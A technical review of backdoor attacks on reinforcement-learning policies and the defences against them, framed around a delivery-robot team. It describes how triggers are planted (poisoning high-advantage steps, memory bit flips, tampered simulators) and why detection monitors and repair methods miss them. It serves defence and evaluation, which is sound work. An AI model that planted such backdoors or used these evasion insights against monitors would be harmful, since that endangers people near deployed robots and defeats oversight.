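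The attacker adds patches only at the steps that matter most to learning, namely those with the largest gap between the return that followed and the critic's estimate. At a poisoning rate of 5%, that is 102 steps in each batch of 2,048. The attacker then trains the policy to respond to the patch with a chosen speed and turning rate, so that the agent goes left, right or straight ahead, or stops.

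The researchers trained the agent in a simulator, then tested it on a real robot by printing one generated patch and laying it on the robot's route. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without the patch and how often the patch made it behave as the attacker intended. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO.

| Attack | Reached goal, PPO | Obeyed patch, PPO | Reached goal, TRPO | Obeyed patch, TRPO |
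|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets, which was nearly perfect in simulation, did worst on the real robot. DGBA's success rate with PPO fell to 43.4% when a single fixed patch replaced the generated ones, to 56.7% without the variations in appearance, and to 51.6% when the attacker chose the steps at random. Tripling the poisoning rate to 15% raised DGBA's success rate only to 89.4%, and with that much poisoning the robot reached its goal 81.6% of the time.

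These results are the best evidence so far that a printed trigger can work outside a simulator, but the paper omits the number of trials behind the percentages and how often an untouched robot made the same movement near the patch. That baseline matters for a target like driving straight ahead. The researchers attribute the benefit of varied patches to the changing LiDAR readings, but they didn't test a robot that had only a camera. The generator also learns which patches work best on the policy, which alone could explain some of the gain.

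The paper describes an attacker who can only add triggers to a small share of the training data, but the attack needs more access than that. Its algorithm also separately updates the policy to push it towards the target movement, and it trains the generator against the policy's weights. A hired training service or the publisher of a finished policy could do this, but a data supplier could not.

### Keeping other programs away from the memory

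Rowhammer requires the attacker to use the same memory chip as the victim, according to Tol and colleagues. The parcel-robot team's best protection is therefore to run nothing on the robot's computer except the robot's own software, and to rent whole machines if it ever moves the policy to a server. But earlier work cited by Tol and colleagues caused bit flips from JavaScript in a web page and even through network traffic, so the robot's computer also shouldn't open web pages or accept connections from strangers.

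Running the agent under a separate user account also helps. The published version of BridgeHammer pauses the victim's program twice, and on Linux an ordinary program can pause only programs that run under its own account. Keeping the weights secret protects less. *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents a way to alter deployed models that requires knowing only their architecture.

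Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The common type repairs one flipped bit in each 64-bit word and detects two, but it can miss three or more. Vyas cites a 2019 study that got past this protection with Rowhammer, as do Tol and colleagues. Error-correcting memory is still worth having, because the team can treat a sudden run of corrected errors as a sign that something is disturbing the memory. *ROBBIN* and *BridgeHammer* don't show how well it would protect against their attacks, since both used an Intel processor that doesn't support it.

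Roy and colleagues propose keeping the weights off pages with known weak cells. They warn that this could waste a lot of memory, because up to 60.9% of pages were vulnerable. For a small policy, the loss could be slight as long as other programs may still use the excluded pages. Even the worst module had about 100,000 pages without known weak cells, and an Atari-sized policy needs 1,650. The team would have to test each robot's memory and change how the operating system assigns pages. The measure wouldn't stop InfRLhammer unless it also covered the page table.

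### Hashing the weights while the robot runs

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler check, which hashes the weights in memory just before the model's first use and stops the model from running if the hash doesn't match the expected value. The check took 2.4 milliseconds for the smallest model and 206 milliseconds for a 24.3-mebibyte model, or roughly 8 milliseconds per mebibyte. At that rate, a policy of the size used for Atari games would take about 50 milliseconds.

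A check at the start misses anything that happens later, so the robot should repeat it. Repeating it every ten seconds would take about 0.5% of one processor's time. A robot moving at walking pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, so the team might want shorter intervals near roads.

The check has to read the weights through the same addresses as the policy. It should then also catch InfRLhammer, because it would read the substituted blocks, but nobody has tried this.

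If the hash is wrong, the robot should stop somewhere safe and save a copy of its memory before restarting. Reloading the policy from disk removes the flipped bits but also destroys the evidence. Roy and colleagues point out that an investigator who loads a fresh copy of the model will find nothing wrong with it.

### A second sensor outside the policy

Hashing doesn't help against DGBA, because its backdoor is already in the approved weights. Giving the policy another sensor doesn't help much either. The TurtleBot3's LiDAR correctly measured the distance to every obstacle, but the backdoored policy still steered the robot towards the obstacles.

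The LiDAR would be more useful to a separate program that can overrule the policy. Suppose this program stops the robot whenever something ahead is closer than 40 centimetres. This rule isn't learned from data, so a printed patch can't influence it. The TurtleBot3 moves at up to 22 centimetres per second, and the study counts a reading below 16 centimetres as a collision, so the program would have about a second, or seven LiDAR scans, to act. A heavier and faster delivery robot would need a longer stopping distance.

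The study didn't test such a rule, and it would prevent only some of the harm. If the LiDAR checks only for obstacles, the robot could still turn off the kerb into an empty lane or stop in the middle of a crossing. The team could add a map of where the robot may drive and forbid it to stop on crossings, but this would require a position estimate accurate enough to tell the pavement from the road, and that estimate shouldn't depend on the same camera.

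## Testing a finished policy and removing a backdoor

Suppose one of the parcel robots turns off the pavement for no obvious reason, and the team suspects its policy has a backdoor. Training the policy further in a clean environment often fails to remove a backdoor. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, tried this on backdoored Breakout agents that scored about 300 without the trigger. The extra training raised their average score with the trigger only from 8.0 to 10.6. Wang and colleagues had the same problem, probably because the trigger rarely appears in clean training. Other defences therefore look for the trigger first and then change the weights.

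### Trigger restoration and BIRD

Trigger restoration is the search for a small change to the input that causes a large loss. BIRD needs the policy's weights, its critic and a clean environment, but no knowledge of the attack. It works in four steps:

1. Search for the change Δ that makes the critic most optimistic, with a penalty for large or scattered changes:

   maximise the average over states of Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)) − penalties

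2. Run the agent with and without Δ, and compare the real returns.
3. If the return collapses, feed the policy inputs containing Δ, find the 10 to 30 most active neurons and set their weights to zero.
4. Retrain the policy with real rewards, showing it Δ part of the time. On clean inputs, keep its action probabilities close to the original ones.

The first step relies on a side effect of reward poisoning. In the corridor example, false rewards would train the critic to assign a high value to turning left at a yellow sticker. A search for inputs that the critic values highly would then find something like the sticker, and a test run would show the cart falling down the stairwell.

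The restored trigger seldom matches the real one exactly, but the two activate many of the same neurons, so BIRD resets neurons before retraining. In one team combat game, the repaired agents won 90.7% of games with the real trigger present, compared with 6.7% without the reset.

To decide whether a policy has a backdoor, BIRD calculates

φ = (return with Δ − return without Δ) / largest possible difference

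and flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower. This is a strict threshold. In the earlier Pong example, the trigger cut the score from 20 to −15, or by 35 of a possible 42 points, so φ is −0.83 and the agent passes. So would any agent whose backdoor barely changes its return.

The table shows Chen, Guo and colleagues' results for repair. The Atari figures are scores and the last two rows are win rates.

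| Task | Before, no trigger | Before, trigger | After, no trigger | After, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 320 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 529 | 543 |
| Q*bert | 13,488 | 150 | 13,389 | 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 1,741 | 1,686 |
| Blocking game, humanoids | 52.8% | 16.5% | 48.2% | 46.7% |
| Race, four-legged bodies | 49.7% | 22.5% | 44.2% | 43.1% |

Detection was less consistent than repair. For each task, the researchers tested five backdoored and five clean policies and reported an F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with each miss or false alarm. On Q*bert the score was 0.909, which means BIRD found every backdoor and wrongly flagged one clean policy. In the blocking game it was 0.667, the same as calling all ten policies backdoored. On Space Invaders, BIRD made no mistakes when the trigger was a 3×3 square. With a 5×5 square it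 scored 0.833, which implies two false alarms, even though the five clean policies were the same. A team should therefore repeat the search before trusting a positive result.

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) independently reran BIRD, using about 30,000 steps for Pong and 50,000 for Breakout. On Pong, where they scored a perfect agent as 1, the repair raised the score with the trigger from 0.03 to 0.96. On Breakout, it raised that score from 16.3 to 19.9 but lowered the score without the trigger from 22.9 to 19.9.

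### SHINE: explaining failed episodes

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, don't assume that the defender has a clean environment. The defender records the agent where it normally operates, and the attacker may show it the trigger there. SHINE then looks for whatever made the agent fail:

1. Train a second model to predict the result of each recorded episode, and use its weights to pick out the steps that mattered most in the failures.
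2. At those steps, hide as much of the observation as possible without changing the agent's action. Whatever remains is the suspected trigger.
3. Retrain the agent in an environment containing the suspected trigger, while limiting how far its behaviour moves from the original.

In the second step, SHINE learns a mask m of zeros and ones, with as few ones as possible, such that π(s ∘ m) stays close to π(s). If the parcel robot turned left because of a sticker on a wall, the mask should hide the pavement and parked cars and leave the sticker visible.

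Yuan and colleagues also prove a limit on how much retraining can change the return in the clean environment:

|J(π) − J(π̂)| ≤ C · max KL(π, π̂)

Here π̂ is the retrained policy, C is a constant, and KL measures how much the action probabilities have changed in the state where they changed most. A second result guarantees that, if the optimisation succeeds, the retrained agent performs at least as well in the poisoned environment as it did before. Neither result guarantees that the backdoor is gone, because both also hold when retraining leaves the policy unchanged.

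SHINE can only explain failures that have already happened. The robot team could use it if the robot saved its camera images from the day it left the pavement. If the attacker hasn't used the trigger yet, it won't appear in the recordings. The method also assumes a single backdoor and, for patches, a fixed shape and position, so a sticker that moves across the image as the robot drives past would be harder to recover.

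Chen, Chin and colleagues couldn't match SHINE's published Atari results, though they used the official code and exchanged several emails with the paper's first author.

### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the weakness

When the trigger is a series of moves by an opponent, the defender has to search sequences of unknown length. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, do this by training an opponent to make the suspect fail. For the search, the defender needs a working environment and the suspect's rewards, but not its weights:

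1. Freeze the suspect's policy. Let the opponent act for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against a four-legged body, and reward it whenever the suspect loses reward.
2. Make the opponent stand still for 50 steps. A triggered agent usually keeps failing even though nothing is happening to it.
3. Give the opponent a large bonus if the suspect falls or earns an abnormally low return, and a large penalty otherwise. Update the opponent with PPO and repeat.
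4. Run the whole search from several random starting conditions. If any run finds a trigger, flag the suspect.

To remove the backdoor, the defender takes the episodes in which the suspect policy failed and searches for a better action at each step. The defender then changes the policy's weights by training it to imitate a mix of these corrected episodes and normal ones.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of body, and classified all of them correctly. The test was easier than it sounds, because in three of the four games the backdoored agents had networks with memory and the clean agents didn't. In the fourth game, sumo, the backdoored humanoids fell so readily that even an untrained opponent could trigger them.

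A single search can easily miss a backdoor. In the hardest case, only 11.6% of runs found a trigger within 2,000 iterations, so a tester would need about 25 runs for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. Guo and colleagues report about six hours for 2,500 iterations on an older graphics card. If that is the time for one run, 25 runs of 2,000 iterations would take about five days on that card.

Chen, Chin and colleagues compared PolicyCleanse with random moves and with their own method, a tree search that tries sequences of moves and extends the ones that hurt the suspect most. The table shows how often each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

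| Test | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged bodies | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Race, humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, backdoor that rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

PolicyCleanse was hardly better than random moves in the first race. The tree search did much better and detected no triggers in clean agents, though its designers ran the comparison. They also found that PolicyCleanse's repair raised the win rate under the trigger in the humanoid race from 34.7% to 39.7%, compared with 47.0% for a clean agent.

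*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), a later paper by PolicyCleanse's first author, reports that both PolicyCleanse and Neural Cleanse, an older method designed for image classifiers, did about as well as guessing on what it calls hard-coded attacks. Their AUROC was near 0.5, which means they ranked triggered behaviour above normal behaviour about half the time.

### Universal Trojan Signatures and TrojAI

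A defender with many agents labelled as clean or backdoored can learn to recognise backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Acharya, Zhou and colleagues train a classifier on such agents to estimate the probability that a new agent has a backdoor. According to Chen, Chin and colleagues, the method needs the policy's weights and clean data, and it covers triggers added to observations but not triggers made up of an opponent's moves.

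Labelled agents are available in TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors that has included rounds on reinforcement learning. The robot team has only one suspect policy and would have to train many clean and backdoored navigation policies before using the method. Vyas and colleagues call the method promising in theory but impractical on the TrojAI benchmarks because of how much training it requires. They give no scores or training times to support this.

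### Attacks that survived BIRD and SHINE

Vyas and colleagues applied BIRD and SHINE to policies carrying InfrectroRL, their attack that edits a few weights after training. In his thesis, Vyas did the same for InfRLhammer, the simulated attack on memory. The table gives average scores after each defence. A perfect Pong score is 21, and an untouched agent scores about 600 on Space Invaders.

| Defence | Attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
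|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330 | 545 |
| SHINE | InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5 | 190 |
| SHINE | InfRLhammer | −20.7 | 35 | 142 |
| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275 | 548 |
| BIRD | InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |
| BIRD | InfRLhammer | −19.3 | 18.9 | 262.5 |

The researchers who designed the attacks also ran all these tests, and they had an interest in seeing the defences fail. The TrojDRL rows are reassuring because they show that the same researchers got both defences to work against an older attack. However, Vyas and colleagues don't report how the repaired InfrectroRL agents played without the trigger, so some of the scores could be low because retraining damaged the agents.

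The thesis also contradicts itself on InfRLhammer's scores after SHINE. The text has 8 on Breakout and 40 on Space Invaders, but the table has 35 and 142. The text of the InfrectroRL chapter has the same 8 and 40, so Vyas may have copied the passage. For InfrectroRL after BIRD on Space Invaders, the thesis has a score of 213.5 and the conference paper has 263.5. All these scores are far below normal play, so the errors don't change the overall result.

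Vyas and colleagues blame the defences' focus on finding triggers in observations, but that can't be the whole explanation, since both defences coped with TrojDRL's patch. For BIRD, a likelier cause is that InfrectroRL never tampers with rewards, so the critic has not been trained to assign the trigger a high value. A search for inputs that the critic rates highly therefore has no signal to follow. Chen, Guo and colleagues had themselves described an attacker who supplies a benign critic as a more challenging case. The switch neuron also doesn't activate until the patch is almost exact, so a nearly correct guess scores no better than a wrong one.

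By the same reasoning, BIRD would probably struggle with SleeperNets, a later attack. In the earlier worked example, an ordinary state had a value of 19.8 and its triggered copy had a value of only 1, so a search for high values would move away from that trigger.

SHINE doesn't rely on the critic to find the trigger, so its failure needs another explanation, possibly the retraining step. In the earlier InfrectroRL example, the hidden signal grew to 172.8. If the target action's score exceeded the others by that much, the chance of the agent trying any other action would be about 1 in 10⁷⁵. PPO would then have no other actions to learn from, even if SHINE had found the trigger. Vyas and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

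Cleaning the file before deployment can't remove the change in InfRLhammer, because the attacker makes it later, in memory. Cleaning may still inconvenience the attacker somewhat, since the retrained weights would need new substitutions.

### The need for a trusted environment

BIRD tests and retrains the policy in an environment that it assumes to be clean. PolicyCleanse and the tree search likewise depend on a simulator that reports the suspect's rewards correctly. The robot team would naturally use the simulator it trained with, but if that simulator contains Daze, each method runs into trouble:

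- BIRD's search gets no hint from the critic, because Daze makes obeying the trigger worth as much as an ordinary state.
- SHINE has few failures to explain, because the simulator discards the harmful action whenever the agent obeys.
- Retraining in the same simulator can put the backdoor back.

Yuan and colleagues dropped the requirement for a clean environment because such environments are hard to obtain. A company that uses a driving policy can seldom build its own simulator of roads and traffic, so it relies on a specialist's simulator, which attackers can also obtain. But SHINE still learns from the rewards and outcomes in the operating environment, so its users have to trust those.

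The robot team should therefore test the policy in an unrelated simulator with its own reward code. Since the physics will differ, the team should measure the effect of a suspected trigger within the second simulator, not compare scores between the two. A few trials with a real robot on a closed course would provide a further check.

### One week with one suspect policy

No published study tests a complete procedure for this situation, but the evidence supports a plan like the following.

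On day 1, the testers save an untouched copy of the policy and any recordings of suspicious behaviour. They set up the second simulator and a training library from different developers. They also find a reference policy for the same task from an unrelated source, or start training one.

On day 2, testers show both policies plausible triggers, such as stickers, printed patches, unusual objects and pedestrians who stop suddenly. If a trigger causes a crash in 1% of episodes, 300 episodes give a 95% chance of at least one crash. If recordings of a failure exist, testers can use SHINE's masking step to find more candidate triggers.

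On **days 3 and 4**, the tester searches for triggers automatically. If the file includes a critic, the tester runs BIRD's search, but also searches directly for patches that lower the real return, because the critic may not have learned the backdoor. The tester uses a tree search to find triggers that are sequences of moves by other agents. The tester repeats each search from several starting points.

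The team should run the same searches on the reference policy to see how easily they find ordinary weaknesses. It should also run them on a copy of that policy with a simple backdoor planted in it, to check whether they can find a backdoor at all.

On **days 5 and 6**, if the searches have found a trigger, the testers try BIRD's neuron reset and retraining in the second simulator. They then test the repaired policy with the trigger, with variations of it and without it, and search again from the beginning.

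**Day 7.** Decide what the results justify:

| Result | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|
| A small change ruins the suspect, and repeated searches find nothing similar for the reference | The suspect probably has a backdoor, and may have more than one |
| The searches find equally damaging changes for both policies | Both are fragile, which isn't evidence that anyone planted a backdoor |
| The searches find the planted backdoor but nothing in the suspect | A backdoor of the planted kind is less likely, but one like InfrectroRL's remains possible |
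| The searches miss the planted backdoor | A negative result for the suspect means nothing |
| The repaired policy plays well with and without the trigger | The repair works against that trigger, but another may remain |

None of these results rules out a backdoor in the suspect policy. If the team has the resources to train a replacement, it should start on the first day, using fresh weights and the second simulator and library, and keep the suspect policy out of deployment in the meantime.

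## Filtering inputs and watching behaviour while the agent runs

The parcel-robot team may have no replacement for a suspect policy, or its supplier may deliver a sealed program that nobody else can retrain. In either case, the team can defend against a backdoor without changing the policy's weights. A filter can clean each observation before the policy receives it, and a monitor can watch the policy's neurons or actions for signs of a trigger.

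### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a filter that rests on a simple fact: normal observations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. It works in three steps:

1. Run the agent in a clean environment and record its observations.
2. Subtract their average μ and find the d directions in which they vary most. These directions span the "safe subspace".
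3. During deployment, project every observation onto this subspace and give the policy the result:

   ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ)

The columns of U are the d directions. Suppose a robot reports the speeds of its left and right wheels, each measured as the difference from that wheel's average. The robot nearly always drives straight, so the two readings are nearly equal, and each pair of readings is a point close to a diagonal line. Projecting a point onto that line replaces both readings with their mean.

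- A normal reading of (3, 3) stays the same.
- A trigger that adds (1, −1) changes the reading to (4, 2). The filter returns (3, 3), and the trigger is gone.
- A trigger that adds (1, 1) changes the reading to (4, 4). The filter returns (4, 4), so the trigger gets through.
- A trigger that adds (2, 0) changes the reading to (5, 3). The filter returns (4, 4), which removes only part of the trigger.

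The filter also removes real information from the policy's input, such as the difference in wheel speeds when the robot turns. Keeping more directions reduces this loss but gives an attacker more directions in which to place a trigger.

### The guarantee and its price

Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, apply the filter to programs that control mobile networks. They restate the guarantee of Bharti and colleagues as

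V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

V* is the value of the best policy when no triggers are present, and V is the value of the filtered policy under attack. D is the number of inputs, the λs are the variances in the discarded directions, and ε is the error from estimating the subspace with limited data. L limits how sharply the policy's output can change when its input changes.

The guarantee assumes that such a limit exists, that the backdoored policy behaves well on normal observations, and that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) also lists the condition that normal observations stay within a fixed range in those directions.

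The number of clean observations the theorem requires grows in proportion to D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). For an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is about 2.8 trillion, ignoring constant factors. Experiments use far fewer, such as the 2,048 that Uddin and colleagues used for a controller with 160 inputs. The theorem therefore explains why the filter can work, but it doesn't guarantee that a filter built from a practical number of observations will.

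Later tests gave conflicting results on how well it works on ordinary patches. The first two rows of the table come from *BehaviorGuard*, and the last two come from Chen and colleagues, who developed *Plan2Cleanse*.

| Game | No trigger, no filter | No trigger, filter | Trigger, no filter | Trigger, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
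| Breakout, short episodes | 22.9 | 21.5 | 16.3 | 21.5 |
| Pong, first point only | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Episode length may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues stopped Breakout after 550 steps and Pong after the first point, which left the filter's small distortions little time to add up. A delivery robot drives for hours, so the longer tests are probably more representative.

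Uddin and colleagues report that the filter restored 100% of the return against TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. But in those tests they first projected every trigger onto the directions that the filter discards, so the filter was almost bound to remove it.

### Triggers that belong to the environment

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) tested in-distribution triggers on two tasks. In one, LavaWorld, an agent has to find the gap in a river of lava to reach a green square on the other side of a grid. Three extra lava squares lie elsewhere on the grid. When they form a cross or a T with the river, the backdoored agent walks into the lava.

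Ashcraft and Karra planted this behaviour by changing only the reward the environment gave when the pattern was in view. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern and entered the lava pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it. In a second task, four agents had to surround a moving target. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one of the four to hold back whenever it was one step from completing the circle, so the trigger was a situation that occurs in every successful chase.

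In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested the filter against a trigger of this kind in Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks tiles out of a wall. Their trigger was one particular missing tile. The filter removed a white square in the corner of the screen, but it did not restore the missing tile, and the agent kept failing. Using more clean samples didn't help, and changing the number of directions made little difference.

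Strictly speaking, this trigger is a borderline case. Vyas and colleagues say the game's mechanics never produce that exact gap, so it doesn't occur naturally, as an in-distribution trigger should. This makes no difference to the filter. Tiles disappear throughout normal play, so the safe subspace has to include the pixels of each tile. A subspace that contains several changes separately also contains every combination of them, including combinations that never occur in the game. For a trigger Δ inside the subspace, with P as the projection and observations measured from their average,

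P(s + Δ) = P(s) + Δ

and the whole trigger reaches the policy. The team could discard the directions that describe the tiles, but then the policy couldn't see which tiles were left to hit.

Uddin and colleagues found the same limit in network data. The more a trigger overlapped with the normal signal, the less return the filter recovered. They also raise an alarm when an observation lies unusually far from its projection, but for overlapping triggers this alarm did no better than chance. A nonlinear classifier could still separate triggered data from clean data perfectly, so the trigger left traces that the linear projection missed. *Recover Triggered States* replaces the projection with a learned model of the environment that predicts the clean observation.

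### Watching the policy's neurons

Vyas and colleagues looked for traces of a backdoor inside the policy. They trained an agent on LavaWorld with a cross of lava as the trigger, then compared the activity of 256 neurons when the agent could see the trigger and when it could see the goal. Many neurons responded differently to the two, even though training had rewarded the agent for reaching either one.

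Their detector needs no triggered examples. It records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron, for instance from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. During deployment, it counts the activations outside these ranges and flags the episode if the count is too high. Even without a trigger, each neuron falls outside that percentile range 4% of the time, so two or three of the 64 do so at a typical step.

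The best version detected 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. The highest AUROC was 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

Those figures are probably optimistic. Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of percentiles with 80 thresholds each and reported the best, but a defender who has never seen the trigger can't choose settings that way. They tested only one task, one kind of trigger and one training algorithm. They also judged whole episodes, and the agent may already be in the lava by the time an episode ends. The method needs access to the network's activations, so it won't work on a program that hides them. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep those activations in range.

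### BehaviorGuard: drift in action probabilities

*BehaviorGuard* monitors the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. For each action k, it measures the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of that probability in clean runs. The drift score at each step is then

drift = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

where pₖ is the current probability. Suppose a robot gives "forward" a probability of 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and gives "left" and "right" 0.1 each, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At an ordinary step it chooses 0.75, 0.13 and 0.12, and the score is about 0.4. When a trigger makes it choose 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the score jumps to about 157.

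But a robot that turns left at a junction for a good reason gets the same value, 157. The means describe the policy's average behaviour and don't depend on the robot's location, so any rare but correct action resembles an attack.

BehaviorGuard scores a whole run by combining its average drift with the share of steps whose drift is rare in clean runs. Contests between agents need a third measure, how abruptly the pattern of drift changes from step to step, because BACKDOORL made the victim's drift unusually uniform rather than large. In a blocking game between humanoids, adding this measure raised the share of attacks detected from 52% to 92%, with false alarms held at 1%.

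BehaviorGuard also intervenes while the agent runs. If the drift score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the policy's action half the time with the action that was most common at that point in clean runs. The table shows scores for the first four tasks and win rates for the rest. The attacks are TrojDRL on the Atari games, BACKDOORL on the contests, and MARNet, an earlier attack on cooperating agents, on the team tasks.

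| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Blocking game, humanoids | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Race, four-legged bodies | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Team task, QMIX algorithm | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
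| Team task, COMA algorithm | 95.1% | 35.7% | 94.2% |

The method also recovered at least 95% of the lost performance against attacks that keep their rewards within the normal range or spread the trigger over several steps. Against the first kind of attack, BIRD recovered 64% and SHINE recovered 72%.

The results are surprisingly good for a crude correction that chooses the replacement action by step number and not by what the agent observes. On Breakout, the protected agent outscored the same agent playing without a trigger. Atari games start almost identically each time, which may make the usual action at a given step a fair guess. For an agent driving on a pavement, the usual action at step 300 could hit a pedestrian. The paper lists continuous actions as future work, although its contests already use them, and it doesn't explain how action probabilities were calculated there.

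Monitoring with BehaviorGuard adds little running time. Calibration took 19 minutes, and 1,000 test episodes took 16.2 minutes, up from 13.8 without it. The projection filter needed 56 minutes of preparation and 77 minutes for the same number of episodes. The team would have to recalibrate BehaviorGuard whenever the policy or its environment changed, and its designers haven't tested it against an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep drift low.

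### PolicyGuard: uncertainty at each step

*PolicyGuard*, by Guo and Huang, uses the agent's observations as well as its actions. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that measures the uncertainty of its predictions, to 20,000 clean episodes. The uncertainty grows when a new combination of observation and action is unlike anything in those episodes.

The model takes complete episodes as input, but monitoring has to happen before an episode ends. Guo and Huang therefore attach the endings of recorded episodes to the steps observed so far, calculate the uncertainty for each combination, and average the middle half of the results. About 64 recorded endings were enough.

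PolicyGuard's average AUROC was 0.856 against TrojDRL's patches on three Atari games and 0.859 against BACKDOORL in four contests. Against Q-Incept, it caught 75% of triggered steps on Pong and 80% on Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of normal steps.

Its tests used only the first four steps after each trigger. Guo and Huang observed that backdoored agents usually failed only after at least seven bad steps in a row on Atari and ten in the contests, so an alarm within four steps leaves time to react. BehaviorGuard's rule of five steps would leave less time. A robot beside a busy road might cause an accident in fewer than seven bad steps.

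Guo and Huang also tried to evade their own monitor by choosing bad actions that it would classify as normal. This backdoor took hold only when they poisoned more than 40% of the training data, and by then the agent played badly without the trigger and the monitor's uncertainty rose again. Random noise in the observations was a bigger problem, because detection dropped sharply once the noise exceeded a magnitude of 0.2. Nobody has tested the method on a real robot's sensors.

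### Plan2Cleanse: steering around a known trigger

The tree search that Chen and colleagues compared with PolicyCleanse is the first stage of Plan2Cleanse. The second stage also uses Monte Carlo tree search, this time to avoid a trigger's effects. The search simulates many possible futures and spends most of its computation on the promising ones.

In the first stage, the planner takes the role of an opponent and looks for moves that make the suspect lose reward:

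1. From the current state, try a move, simulate the suspect's response and record the reward it loses.
2. Divide the space of possible moves into regions, each containing the points closest to one of the moves already tried.
3. Pick the next move at random, either from the whole space or from the region around the most damaging move so far.
4. Credit each move in a sequence with the worst outcome that can follow it.

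The search needed 46 simulated steps on average to find a trigger in the humanoid race, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. For Atari patches, the planner divides the screen into 49 cells and paints over one at a time. If painting over exactly one of the cells changes the agent's action, that cell gets a vote. Across four patch designs, 70% to 94% of the votes went to the correct cell.

The second stage runs during deployment. When an opponent's move falls into a region that the search has marked as dangerous, the planner takes over from the policy. It simulates the policy's action and many slightly altered ones for a few steps each, then picks the action with the highest return.

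In the humanoid race, replanning raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, which was higher than the win rate of an agent without a backdoor. In the four-legged race, it won only 31.3% of matches, compared with 40.3% after PolicyCleanse's retraining. In a simulated mobile network, it brought data rates back above 11.5 gigabytes a second, close to the normal 12.1. On Pong, it restored the score from 0.03 to 0.95, but only to 0.75 with a larger 5×5 patch.

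Each replanned decision takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the races, 600 to 1,000 on Atari and 50 in the network. The network planner took 26.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. A robot that makes 60 decisions a second has 16.7 milliseconds for each, so even this small search would be too slow to run for every decision. The robot would also need an onboard simulator that can reproduce the scene in front of it, including the pedestrians.

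Replanning protects only against triggers that the first stage finds. In the hardest network test, the search missed about a quarter of the triggers, and the policy would respond to those as the attacker intended.

### False alarms per hour

A monitor that is wrong once in a thousand decisions sounds reliable. At 60 decisions a second, a robot makes 216,000 decisions an hour, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 216 false alarms, or one every 17 seconds. The published settings are much looser:

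| Monitor | False alarms per decision | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.1% | 216 |
| Distance from the projection, Uddin and colleagues | 1% | 2,160 |
| Single-step drift, *BehaviorGuard* | 5% | 10,800 |
| PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang | about 10% | about 21,600 |

The second and third rates follow from thresholds at the 99th and 95th percentiles of clean data, and the last was measured against Q-Incept. The table omits the detector by Vyas and colleagues because its 3% rate applies to whole episodes.

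BehaviorGuard acts only after five high scores in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.05⁵, or about one false intervention every 15 hours. But neighbouring camera frames look alike, so errors cluster. If each high score has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the rule is met at about 4,400 steps an hour. The paper doesn't report how often its rule fires in clean runs, so the team would have to measure this on its own robot.

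To cut false alarms to one a day, the robot would need a rate of about one in five million decisions. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about three days of clean driving with no alarms, or longer if false alarms cluster. The test should include rain, low sun and crowds, because unusual but harmless scenes cause most false alarms in monitors of this kind.

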